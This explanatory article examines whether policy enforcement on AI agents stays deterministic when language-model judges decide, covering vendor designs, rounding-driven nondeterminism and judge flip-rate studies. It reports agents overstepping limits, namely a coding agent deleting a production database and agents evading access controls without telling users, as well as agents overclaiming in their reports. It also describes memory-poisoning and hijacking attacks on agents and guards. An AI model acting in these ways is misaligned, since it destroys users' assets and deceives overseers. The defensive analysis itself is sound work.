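# Can Agent Policy Enforcement Stay Deterministic When It Depends on Language Model Judges?

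## How an agent's action is allowed or denied, and what "deterministic" means

Agent policy enforcement means checking an AI agent's actions against a set of rules before the actions take effect. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying out money, and other software carries them out. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a function that has an effect outside the model. Organisations that deploy agents need to allow some tool calls and block others, and they often have to explain afterwards to an auditor or a customer why a particular call was allowed or denied.

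Vendors often describe this checking as deterministic. A deterministic procedure always gives the same output for the same input. Code that compares a payment with a spending limit is deterministic. But many policies are written in ordinary language and depend on what somebody meant. To apply them, software generally needs a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

### The path of one refund

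Suppose a shop selling kitchen appliances lets an agent handle complaints. The shop's policy allows the agent to refund at most $75, and only when the complaint describes a defect. The $75 limit is a concrete rule, which code can check exactly by comparing two numbers. The defect condition is a semantic policy, because applying it requires interpreting the customer's words. A customer writes that her kettle leaks from the base whenever she fills it, and asks for the $60 she paid.

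The agent's model responds with a proposed tool call containing the name of the refund function, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text that the surrounding software recognises as a request. A component called the enforcement point intercepts this request and passes it, with the relevant facts, to the decision point. The decision point applies the policy to the request and the facts, and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask a person. The enforcement point then forwards the call to the payment system, blocks it, or holds it until an employee answers.

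This division of labour is older than AI agents. Nathalie Baracaldo, a security researcher at IBM, describes it in *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a survey of how developers now enforce policies on language-model applications. Baracaldo explains that conventional access-control systems also store policies separately, so that staff can change a rule without touching the application. The agent must not be able to bypass the enforcement point. If the shop's agent could reach the payment system by another route, even correct verdicts would offer little protection.

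Systems differ in when they check an agent's action. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points in an agent's working cycle at which a check can run, including one immediately before a tool call executes. The application hosting the agent submits a complete description of the situation, called a snapshot, to the decision point. The decision point keeps no state between calls, so the snapshot must include anything that affects the verdict, such as how much the agent has already refunded today. Google Cloud intervenes a step earlier, when the model's response is on its way back to the agent. Its gateway replaces a denied tool call in the response with a denial message, which includes a reason that the agent can pass on to the customer.

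Sometimes a check can't be completed because a service times out or a fact is missing. A system that fails closed then denies the action. Microsoft's specification requires this for runtime errors, and in Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples*, a policy that compares a missing field with a value also results in a denial. Failing closed protects the shop's money, but during an outage, customers such as the woman with the leaking kettle get nothing.

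### Four properties behind one word

Microsoft's *Glossary* defines deterministic policy enforcement as a system that applies rules "exactly as written, with no ambiguity", and gives the example of a ban on shell access that holds every time. That definition combines getting the same result each time with getting the result the rule requires. Databricks promotes policies in the database language SQL as "deterministic, auditable, and easy to enforce", which adds a third quality, a record that someone can inspect. Each of these qualities can occur alone, as four imaginary refund checkers show, though buyers may reasonably assume that they come together.

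| Property | Meaning | A refund checker with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The identical input always gets the same verdict | Unlogged code that allows any complaint containing the word "broken". It always refunds a customer who is "heartbroken" about the colour, and always refuses one whose kettle "doesn't work". |
| Invariant | Inputs that differ in form but not in meaning get the same verdict | An unlogged model that its supplier updates overnight. On Monday it allows every wording of the leaking-kettle complaint, and on Tuesday it refuses every wording. |
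| Auditable | A record shows what the checker received, which policy applied and what the verdict was | A model that logs the complaint, the policy, the verdict and a reason each time, although its verdicts on the leaking kettle change from run to run and from wording to wording. |
| Correct | The verdict is one that the policy, properly read, supports | An unlogged model that gets every clear case right and wavers over a kettle that takes nine minutes to boil, which a sensible reader could call either defective or merely slow. |

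Strictly speaking, only repeatability is determinism. But a checker whose verdict on the same message changes from minute to minute cannot be invariant in any useful way either, because a message repeated word for word is a trivial case of a message with the same meaning. After the overnight update, the checker counts as invariant but not repeatable only because different wordings are compared within a single day.

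If a policy has exactly one right answer for every case, a checker that is always right must also be repeatable. The $75 limit is such a policy, and a few lines of code can check every amount correctly and give the same answer every time. The defect condition has borderline cases, where opposite verdicts may both be defensible. It also has clear cases, which a checker can get wrong every time. Making the defect check repeatable would therefore not improve its answers.

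A checker also depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. One Databricks sample policy allows a request only if its tag names a project eligible for spending. The company points out that the caller supplies the tag, so the policy cannot establish whether the caller has permission to charge that project. The code gives repeatable verdicts, but anyone who enters an eligible project number can pass the check. A shop could make the same mistake by having the agent fill in a "reason" field and writing code that allows the refund when the field contains "defect". The code would always give the same verdict on the same field, but the model that the check is meant to control would decide whether the request involved a defect.

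### Matching the policy to the enforcement

Baracaldo sorts policies and mechanisms along two axes. Policy definitions range from strict, as in a formal policy language, to fuzzy, as in an instruction to avoid flattery. Enforcement ranges from hard mechanisms, which are deterministic and often come with guarantees, to soft ones, which rely on machine-learning models, behave stochastically (with an element of chance) and come with no guarantees. She treats the axes as separate because developers can and do pair any kind of policy with any kind of mechanism.

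One of her examples is content moderation. A list of forbidden words is a strict definition that code can enforce by matching text. "Prevent hateful speech" is a fuzzy definition, and a model trained to recognise such speech enforces it softly. She considers both combinations of definition and enforcement adequate and sometimes recommends using them together. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, is fuzzier because researchers are still working out what it consists of. She thinks soft enforcement is the best anyone can do there, and that leaving the risk unaddressed can lead to deaths.

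The $75 limit belongs in the strict and hard region of this map. The defect condition belongs in the fuzzy and soft region, where a judge checks it. A judge is a language model that receives an action and a policy and outputs whether the action complies. Baracaldo marks another region between these two for methods that split a complex instruction into small pieces and use software to monitor, verify and, if necessary, redo the model's work on each piece. Her example is Mellea, a programming library from her own employer. She labels one region undesirable and calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement. It contains strict policies for which hard mechanisms exist, but which the developer has instead put in a language model's prompt.

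A shop relies on prompting alone when its only safeguard is the line "never refund more than $75" in the agent's standing instructions. The instruction makes an $89 refund less likely, but if the model proposes one anyway, no separate component can block it before it reaches the payment system. Microsoft gave another reason to distrust prompts when it introduced its specification in June 2026: the instruction travels in the same stream of text as the user's messages, retrieved documents and tool results, and an attacker may have written some of that text.

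Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly instructed to change nothing. She blames the use of a prompt instead of access control. One incident shows that such instructions can fail but is little evidence of how often they do. She also cites an experiment by Rishi Jha and colleagues, who exposed agents to harmless faults such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs that met a simulated error, the agent took dangerous actions, including attempts to get around access controls, and in over half of these failures it never told the user. The experiment tested reactions to faults, not compliance with a written policy, so the figure does not estimate how often prompts fail. It does support her argument that defences must be outside the model.

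Placing the check outside the agent is not sufficient either. Baracaldo reports on FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents that relied on policies in prompts, as well as GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, three systems that use language models to guard other agents. A judge at an enforcement point is still an improvement on a prompt, because the gate can block a call no matter what the agent's model outputs, but the judge's decision is still not deterministic. Baracaldo accepts describing good behaviour in a prompt as guidance, but objects to counting that description as enforcement when a hard mechanism is available.

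### Microsoft: no model in the final decision

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. A week earlier, its developers had decided in *ADR 0004* (2026), an architecture decision record, that declarative rules would determine whether to allow or deny each action, with no language model involved in the decision. They wanted a control system that engineers could test and auditors could follow, and that would fail safely. They wrote that a verdict could not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". Speed also mattered. Guards based on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each check, whereas Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports that the toolkit itself adds less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases.

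According to the decision record, the drawback is that nuanced reasoning about open text has to happen outside the enforcement path, for example when people draft policies or review the findings of trial runs. The toolkit can therefore enforce the refund policy's $75 limit on every call, but it cannot itself determine whether a leaking kettle is defective. The shop would have to reduce the defect condition to something code can check, or send those refunds to an employee.

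Even at launch, deterministic enforcement was less clearly separated from interpretation than the record suggests. The announcement lists a "semantic intent classifier" in the toolkit's policy engine to counter goal hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an agent to the attacker's own purpose. Classifying intent requires interpreting meaning, whatever kind of model the classifier uses.

The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft is building into version 5.0 of the toolkit, instead lets developers attach "annotators", which may be classifiers, language models or outside services, that run before the rules. The rule engine receives their answers as evidence, along with the tool's name and arguments. The shop could now write a rule that denies any refund above $75 and any refund the judge has not labeled "defect". Code still issues every verdict, in keeping with the earlier decision,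 but the verdict on a $60 refund depends on the judge's answer.

Microsoft's definition of "deterministic" allows the verdict to change when the judge's answer changes. Under the specification, the same policy file, snapshot, mode and "dispatcher outputs" must produce the same verdict, and those outputs include the judge's answer. If the judge finds a defect in the morning and none in the afternoon, the engine will allow the refund and then refuse it, and both verdicts will satisfy the definition. The guarantee covers the step from evidence to verdict, but it does not make the customer's outcome repeatable. It is still useful because an auditor who has the judge's recorded answer can confirm that the verdict followed from it. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026), a marketing piece, blurs this distinction by counting language-model judges as part of "deterministic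 control logic".

### Google: a model applies the constraint as written

Google Cloud uses a language model to evaluate each proposed tool call at run time against constraints that an administrator writes in plain English. The constraints are not first translated into a policy language. The model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of available tools, the constraints and the proposed call. It checks whether the call complies with the constraints and, unless the administrator turns this off, whether the call matches what the user asked for. A call must pass every check that is switched on.

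Google's main argument for this design is that fixed permissions miss some unwanted actions. In its example, a user asks an agent to read each morning's email and process what it can. A stranger sends a message telling assistants to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. A permission system would allow the forwarding because the agent has permission to send email. A check on the action's meaning can catch it because nobody with authority over the agent asked for it. Google also wants compliance staff to be able to write rules that are too complex to hard-code, or that change often, without redeploying software. It presents the service as an addition to identity-based permissions and rate limits, which remain in place.

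One of Google's examples is a constraint against automated refunds above $75, which the model applies to an order of $89. This departs from Baracaldo's advice, because the limit is strict and code could enforce it with certainty. Google Cloud also advises authors to use hard numbers when they write constraints, because a language model performs better with a "$50 limit" than with a word like "reasonable". The constraints a model applies best are therefore often the ones where a model is least necessary. The defect condition is a better use of the design, because the model can read the complaint in the conversation.

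In an example from the same guidance, a constraint forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user states in the chat that a named vice-president has approved the budget, and the policy engine allows the call because the conversation documents an approval. But the conversation shows only that the user claimed approval. If the constraint requires actual approval from a manager, a false claim would produce a wrong verdict, even if the model returned the same verdict every time.

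Each evaluation leaves a record that lets an auditor follow the decision, which a bare "allow" would not. The sample entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows an allowed refund with the verdict, a one-sentence rationale and the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processed, 1,859. But the rationale is also written by a model, and it doesn't guarantee that the same request would get the same verdict again. For unexpected verdicts, Google's troubleshooting table suggests checking the policy's scope and wording, and whether rules conflict, but it doesn't list variation in the model itself as a cause.

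### Databricks: a choice between code and a judge

Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI, offers both kinds of decision. It recommends a SQL function for precise rules about a tool's name, an argument or the length of a message, and a judge for questions of intent, topic or tone that no exact rule captures. Customers can also write policies in Python when a rule needs pattern matching or a call to another service. All of these run at a gateway that intercepts requests before they reach a model or tool and responses when they come back.

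Databricks illustrates the boundary with a ban on legal and investment topics. Its SQL version blocks any message containing "lawsuit", "legal advice" or "investment advice". This rule always gives the same result for the same message, but it blocks someone who mentions a lawsuit in passing and misses someone who asks whether to sue without using the listed words. Databricks concedes that a keyword list can be too blunt and recommends a language model judge for nuanced topics. The Databricks customer describes what the judge should and shouldn't flag. The judge returns a yes-or-no flag with a confidence score, and the interaction is blocked if the answer is yes.

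This scheme would split the refund policy into two checks. A SQL function would compare the amount with $75, and could return a third verdict, ASK, to hold a sensitive call until a person approves it. A judge would check the defect condition, but with less context than Google's model has, because Databricks does not give judges on tool servers earlier messages. The tool call would therefore probably have to include the complaint.

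Databricks is also the most direct of the three companies about how using a judge makes enforcement less predictable. It warns that even with a good prompt, "the same input can occasionally get different verdicts", and its only explanation is that the evaluator is a model. It tells customers to give the judge a tie-breaker so that it decides borderline cases consistently, and to test a new policy without blocking anything before they enforce it.

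## Why the same model can answer the same question differently

Some of the variation that Databricks warns about is deliberate. Software that runs language models normally adds randomness to the choice of words, which operators can often switch off. The rest comes from rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, which change with how much other work the server is doing.

### From scores to a verdict

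A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. If a judge answers with a single word, its verdict depends on one such step.

Suppose that only "allow" and "deny" have any real chance of being that word. The probability of "allow" then depends only on the margin m, which is the score for "allow" minus the score for "deny":

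p(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose that, for the customer whose kettle leaks from the base, "allow" scores 27.5 and "deny" scores 22.5. The margin is 5, so the probability of "allow" is 99.3%. If the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, it will refuse the refund in about seven of every thousand identical requests.

Temperature controls how often that happens. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the margin to 10 and cuts the refusals to about one in 22,000. Dividing by zero is impossible, so serving software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no random draw.

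A random seed is the starting value from which a pseudo-random number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers. The software uses these numbers to draw tokens, so the same seed and the same probabilities produce the same tokens. The seed doesn't keep the probabilities the same, and it has no effect under greedy decoding, which doesn't draw tokens at random.

Temperature zero therefore guarantees the same verdict only if the scores are the same each time, and on most servers they aren't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, the researcher Horace He gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

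All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This is mildly encouraging for judges, because a one-word answer would have ended long before that point. But the test used a single prompt about well-known facts. When a judge rules on a borderline refund, the possible answers may be much closer in probability from the first token.

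### How other customers' requests change a sum

The scores vary because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. A floating-point number, the usual format for such calculations, keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose it keeps three, and a program has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If the program starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

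Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order produces about 1.008, but adding the 1 before the 0.0027 produces exactly 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders produce the same result. A model performs a vast number of such additions to produce each score.

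The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Servers combine requests from different customers into a batch because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores and one request rarely keeps them all busy. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each request's sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and then adds the partial totals. Splitting the sum changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how the results are rounded.

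The batch size depends on server load. A refund request may share the GPU with two others on a quiet night, while the same request may share it with sixty at noon. He points out that the server can still count as deterministic, since the same full set of requests gives the same outputs. However, the shop controls only its own request.

This account corrects a common explanation, which blames the unpredictable timing of the GPU's parallel cores. He quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of that view. When he multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, he got identical bits every time. But the results for one row differed when he computed it alone and in a batch of 2,048 rows.

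Timing or other hardware effects can still change the answer in some set-ups. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 with nothing else in the batch. They still got more than one answer with the default software for the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The variation stopped after they disabled that software. An operator who wants repeatable verdicts must therefore check individual components as well as batching.

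*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of load by giving the same 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once, using greedy decoding. The wording of the solution changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Yet Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, because newly correct answers nearly offset newly wrong ones. A shop that monitored only its judge's average accuracy could therefore miss that customers were getting different verdicts as load changed during the day.

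The output of the agent's own model can vary too. In a sample of 188 queries that call for a function, Qi and colleagues found two where changing the batch shape changed the function call the model generated. In such cases, even a perfectly repeatable judge would receive a different request to check.

### Why rounding flips only close verdicts

Most of these errors have no visible effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times in batches of two to 16 requests, using four models on four kinds of processor. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

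The larger shifts occurred when a token's probability was between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so softmax must cause the difference. In the two-word case, a small change in the margin moves the probability p of "allow" by about p(1 − p) times that change. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the higher score, however small the difference, so rounding flips a verdict only when it reverses the order of the scores. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens and changed the rest of the answer. That drop of 0.125 is the smallest step BF16 can represent for numbers of that size.

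The table applies an error of one such step to each score in two invented refund cases. The error is far smaller than the margin for the complaint about the leak, but larger than the margin for the borderline complaint about a kettle that takes nine minutes to boil.

| Complaint | Server | Score for "allow" | Score for "deny" | Margin | Probability of "allow" | Verdict at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
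| Leaks from the base | Quiet | 27.5 | 22.5 | 5 | 99.3% | Allow |
| Leaks from the base | Busy | 27.375 | 22.625 | 4.75 | 99.1% | Allow |
| Nine minutes to boil | Quiet | 24.625 | 24.5 | 0.125 | 53.1% | Allow |
| Nine minutes to boil | Busy | 24.5 | 24.625 | −0.125 | 46.9% | Deny |

A clear refusal is as stable as a clear approval. If the customer only dislikes the colour and the margin is −5, the same error does not change the "deny" verdict.

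Some model providers also return the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so the shop could set its own threshold and allow a refund only when "allow" reaches 90%, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.2 instead of zero. The refund for the slow kettle would then be refused whether the server was quiet or busy, but decisions on complaints that score close to 90% would become unstable. A threshold can make the judge more cautious, but some cases will always fall near it.

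Fu and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to estimate, from a single run, how sensitive an answer is to rounding. This is straightforward for a one-word verdict, because the sensitivity depends only on the margin. The number of real cases that fall close to the threshold depends on the policy and the judge, and researchers have to measure it by experiment.

### What reasoning before the verdict adds

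Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and each token of that reasoning is another chance for rounding to flip a near-tie. If rounding changed one token in a thousand, independently of the others, a one-token verdict would change in 0.1% of cases, but a 1,000-token text would diverge somewhere in 63% of cases.

The first changed token can also shift the judge's margin by more than the rounding error that caused it, because the model then continues from a different text. A judge that starts with "The boiling time suggests" may weigh the case differently from one that starts with "The customer only says", and its final margin may move by far more than 0.125. So a complaint with a wide margin after one chain of reasoning could get the opposite verdict after another.

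For their NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of eight, 16 or 32 requests. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed across configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

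In one of the researchers' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They found that such narrow gaps were common in reasoning models.

On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's results varied across the 12 configurations, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in accuracy and about 9,000 tokens in answer length. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long chains of reasoning, the standard deviations were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

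These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical judge. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while a judge may need a few hundred to assess a kettle. Some configurations differed in hardware as well as batch size, and on a set of 30 problems, one changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points. Runs that reason differently can also reach the same conclusion, as they did for most of the 790 problems in Xin and colleagues' test. The direction of the effect is still clear, and Fu and colleagues also expect shorter answers to be less exposed. A shop could ask its judge to give the verdict before the explanation, although it would lose any accuracy that the reasoning adds.

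Higher precision makes flips rarer because rounding is finer, but it doesn't eliminate them, because the order of addition still varies. Calculating in FP32 also takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

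### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant computation removes the cause by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. He identified three operations in a language model that need this change because they involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. A batch-invariant judge can still change its verdict when a customer rewords the complaint.

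For matrix multiplication, the software normally chooses the fastest routine for each batch size, but Horace He's version uses one routine for all sizes and loses about 20% of the speed. Attention is harder because the software often has to split a long sum to keep the GPU busy, and the number of pieces normally depends on how much other work there is. His version keeps the pieces the same size instead, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many other requests are in the batch. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

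vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, now offers this as an option that an operator can switch on with one setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs with "compute capability" 8.0 or higher, on three families of AMD Instinct processors and on Intel processors that support the Triton programming language. The developers have tested it with a long list of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and much of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 series. SGLang, another serving program, has a similar deterministic mode.

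One of vLLM's examples uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so repeatability does not require temperature zero. This would be an odd choice for a judge, because the same input would get the same verdict every time, but a different seed could have produced a different one. Xin and colleagues also found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed when another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

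The main drawback is speed. In He's test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with vLLM's default settings, and 42 to 55 seconds with the new routines. Xin and colleagues measured the current versions on four H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded runs in which the queue of requests kept growing. A judge that writes only a short verdict would lose less time than these ratios suggest, because it produces few tokens.

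Making a judge deterministic can also slow down other applications that share its server. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond and colleagues showed that a single request for deterministic output can force the whole batch onto the slower routines, which reduced throughput by 56%. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, checks them by recalculating in a fixed order, and regenerates any that don't match.

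Several groups have reduced the slowdown this year. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and that results vary because the software switches between them. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine which routine runs, and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard serving. Qi and colleagues protect only the requests that need repeatable results, by always sending them to the GPU in a batch of the same shape. One version of their method added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching in the PyTorch library. *CoRun* (2026) also uses fixed shapes, filling unused places in the batch with padding. These are research systems, but their results suggest that repeatable serving does not have to be as slow as it is in vLLM and SGLang.

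These methods guarantee identical results only on one fixed set-up. Detent's outputs match only for the same model, hardware arrangement and fixed values, and BlockLock's only for the same batch size. Moving the judge to a different type of GPU can still change its scores, because batch-invariant routines depend on the processor's design. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to remove that dependence by restricting all arithmetic to operations that follow a common standard. Until such methods are in general use, an auditor will need the same kind of hardware as well as the same model to reproduce a verdict exactly.

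### What a hosted model leaves out of reach

An organization that runs its own open-weight judge can choose the hardware, the serving software and the date of every update. One that rents a judge through a provider's API controls few of these. It cannot see which other requests share the batch, and providers are withdrawing some settings that customers used to have.

Anthropic has long told developers that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it rejects any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a non-default temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's model for high-volume work, which might otherwise be suitable as a judge. Customers cannot switch off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, so asking for only a verdict does not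 avoid the extra exposure to variation that reasoning brings. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that a user posted on the company's forum.

Setting a seed has never guaranteed the same answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now lists the seed setting as deprecated and promises only a "best effort" to return the same result. Each response may carry a fingerprint that identifies the server's configuration, so customers can notice when it changes. OpenAI says that it may update the numerical configuration a few times a year, and that answers have a small chance of differing even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says that some variation under those conditions is "not uncommon".

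Customers can usually prevent silent changes to the model itself by pinning a version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, including the newer IDs that contain no date. Some shorter names for its older models point to the most recent version instead. OpenAI offers dated versions of some models alongside names such as "chat-latest", and its *Changelog* says the model behind that name will change regularly. A judge that runs under such a name could change its verdicts overnight without any action by the shop.

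Anthropic says that even when a model is pinned, it can change the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety and the logic that picks tokens. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same model ID. These differences should rarely change the verdict on a clear-cut complaint, but they could change it on a borderline one.

Pinned versions also expire. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A shop whose judge uses either model has to replace that model, and the new one can assign different margins to every complaint, including those that the old judge decided the same way each time.

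## How often judges change their verdicts

Rounding reverses a verdict only when the judge's scores for "allow" and "deny" are nearly equal. Researchers measure how often that happens by submitting the same cases repeatedly and counting the verdicts that change. In the 2026 experiments, one judge never changed a verdict and another changed about one in eight. Researchers have also reworded the policy, the user's request or the text under judgement, while keeping the meaning, to test whether the verdict stays the same.

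Few of these experiments resembled the shop's refund check. Most of the judges decided whether an agent's action or a chatbot's answer was safe, and a few compared two answers. The results show roughly how often judges change their verdicts and how much that differs between models, but a shop would still have to test its own judge on its own policy.

### The same case, submitted again

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five judges to label records of agents at work "safe" or "unsafe" under a six-clause safety policy. One clause forbids sharing user data without authorisation, and another forbids consequential actions that the user did not verify. The researchers submitted each case three times, unchanged, at temperature zero and compared the verdicts in pairs. The share of pairs that disagree is the judge's noise floor, or its flip rate on identical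 input.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a noise floor of 0.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 1.1%, DeepSeek-V3.2 5.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 6.8%. These four are small, cheap models of the kind companies use for automated checks. The fifth judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was the flagship of its family but had a noise floor of 6.3%, so a more capable model does not necessarily give more repeatable verdicts.

Pairwise rates understate how many cases are unstable. When one of three verdicts differs from the other two, only two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of unstable cases is 1.5 times the noise floor. That works out to 51 of 500 cases for GPT-5.4-mini and two of 200 for Claude Haiku.

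The noise floor can also change over time and between policies. When Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement later, Claude Haiku's rose to 2.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 4.8%, while DeepSeek's fell to 3.7%. They suggest that the providers may have updated the models. Claude Haiku's rise is only about five more unstable cases, so chance could explain some of it. Under a second safety policy with a different structure, Claude Haiku's noise floor was 7.6%, or about 17 of 150 cases, and chance is a much less likely explanation for that difference.

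In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on a task closer to enforcement. Each guard read the user's request, the agent's history and a proposed tool call, then decided whether to block the call. Their test set, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 such cases from banking, travel, Slack and office scenarios, each labelled safe or unsafe.

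The flip rate they use as a noise floor combines variation between runs with sensitivity to whitespace. They compared each guard's verdicts on the original request with its verdicts on a placebo version, with a space added at the end and double spaces reduced to single ones. A person would not notice the difference, but the model receives a slightly different sequence of tokens.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its 3,660 verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 1.7%, GLM 5.2 changed 6.1%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, changed 12.7%. Rounding may affect gpt-oss-120b more because it writes out its reasoning first, but the experiment did not test that cause separately. The researchers also ran one model, Gemma 4 26B, on a cloud provider's managed service and on their own server. The two copies' verdicts differed on 1.8% of the steps, so moving the same model to a different server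 can change some verdicts.

### Where the flips fall

Most flips on unchanged inputs come from a small group of cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judges compare each pair of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall but about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed, so all its flips must have come from roughly an eighth of the items. Flip rates also differed widely between judges from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%.

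*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents that had skipped part of their assigned reading admitted it in their reports. The model judged each of 774 reports eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a report made an explicit false claim or was merely misleading.

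This fits the account of rounding errors in near-ties, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had already suggested in *Safer or Luckier?* for 11 older judges that compared the safety of two answers. When they repeated the run at temperature zero, between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed. They suggest that a changed verdict may simply mean that the judge rates the two answers about equally.

Deliberate randomness adds more flips. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two older OpenAI models at temperatures of one and zero. Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict every time on 22 of 29 questions, but its flip rate on one of the other seven was 50%.

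These rates measure how consistent judges are, not how accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), one judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of cases but matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

### Rewriting the policy

If a shop rewrites its refund policy without changing the meaning, for example by using a new template or replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", the verdicts should stay the same. Weng and colleagues tested this by keeping each case fixed and changing only the policy.

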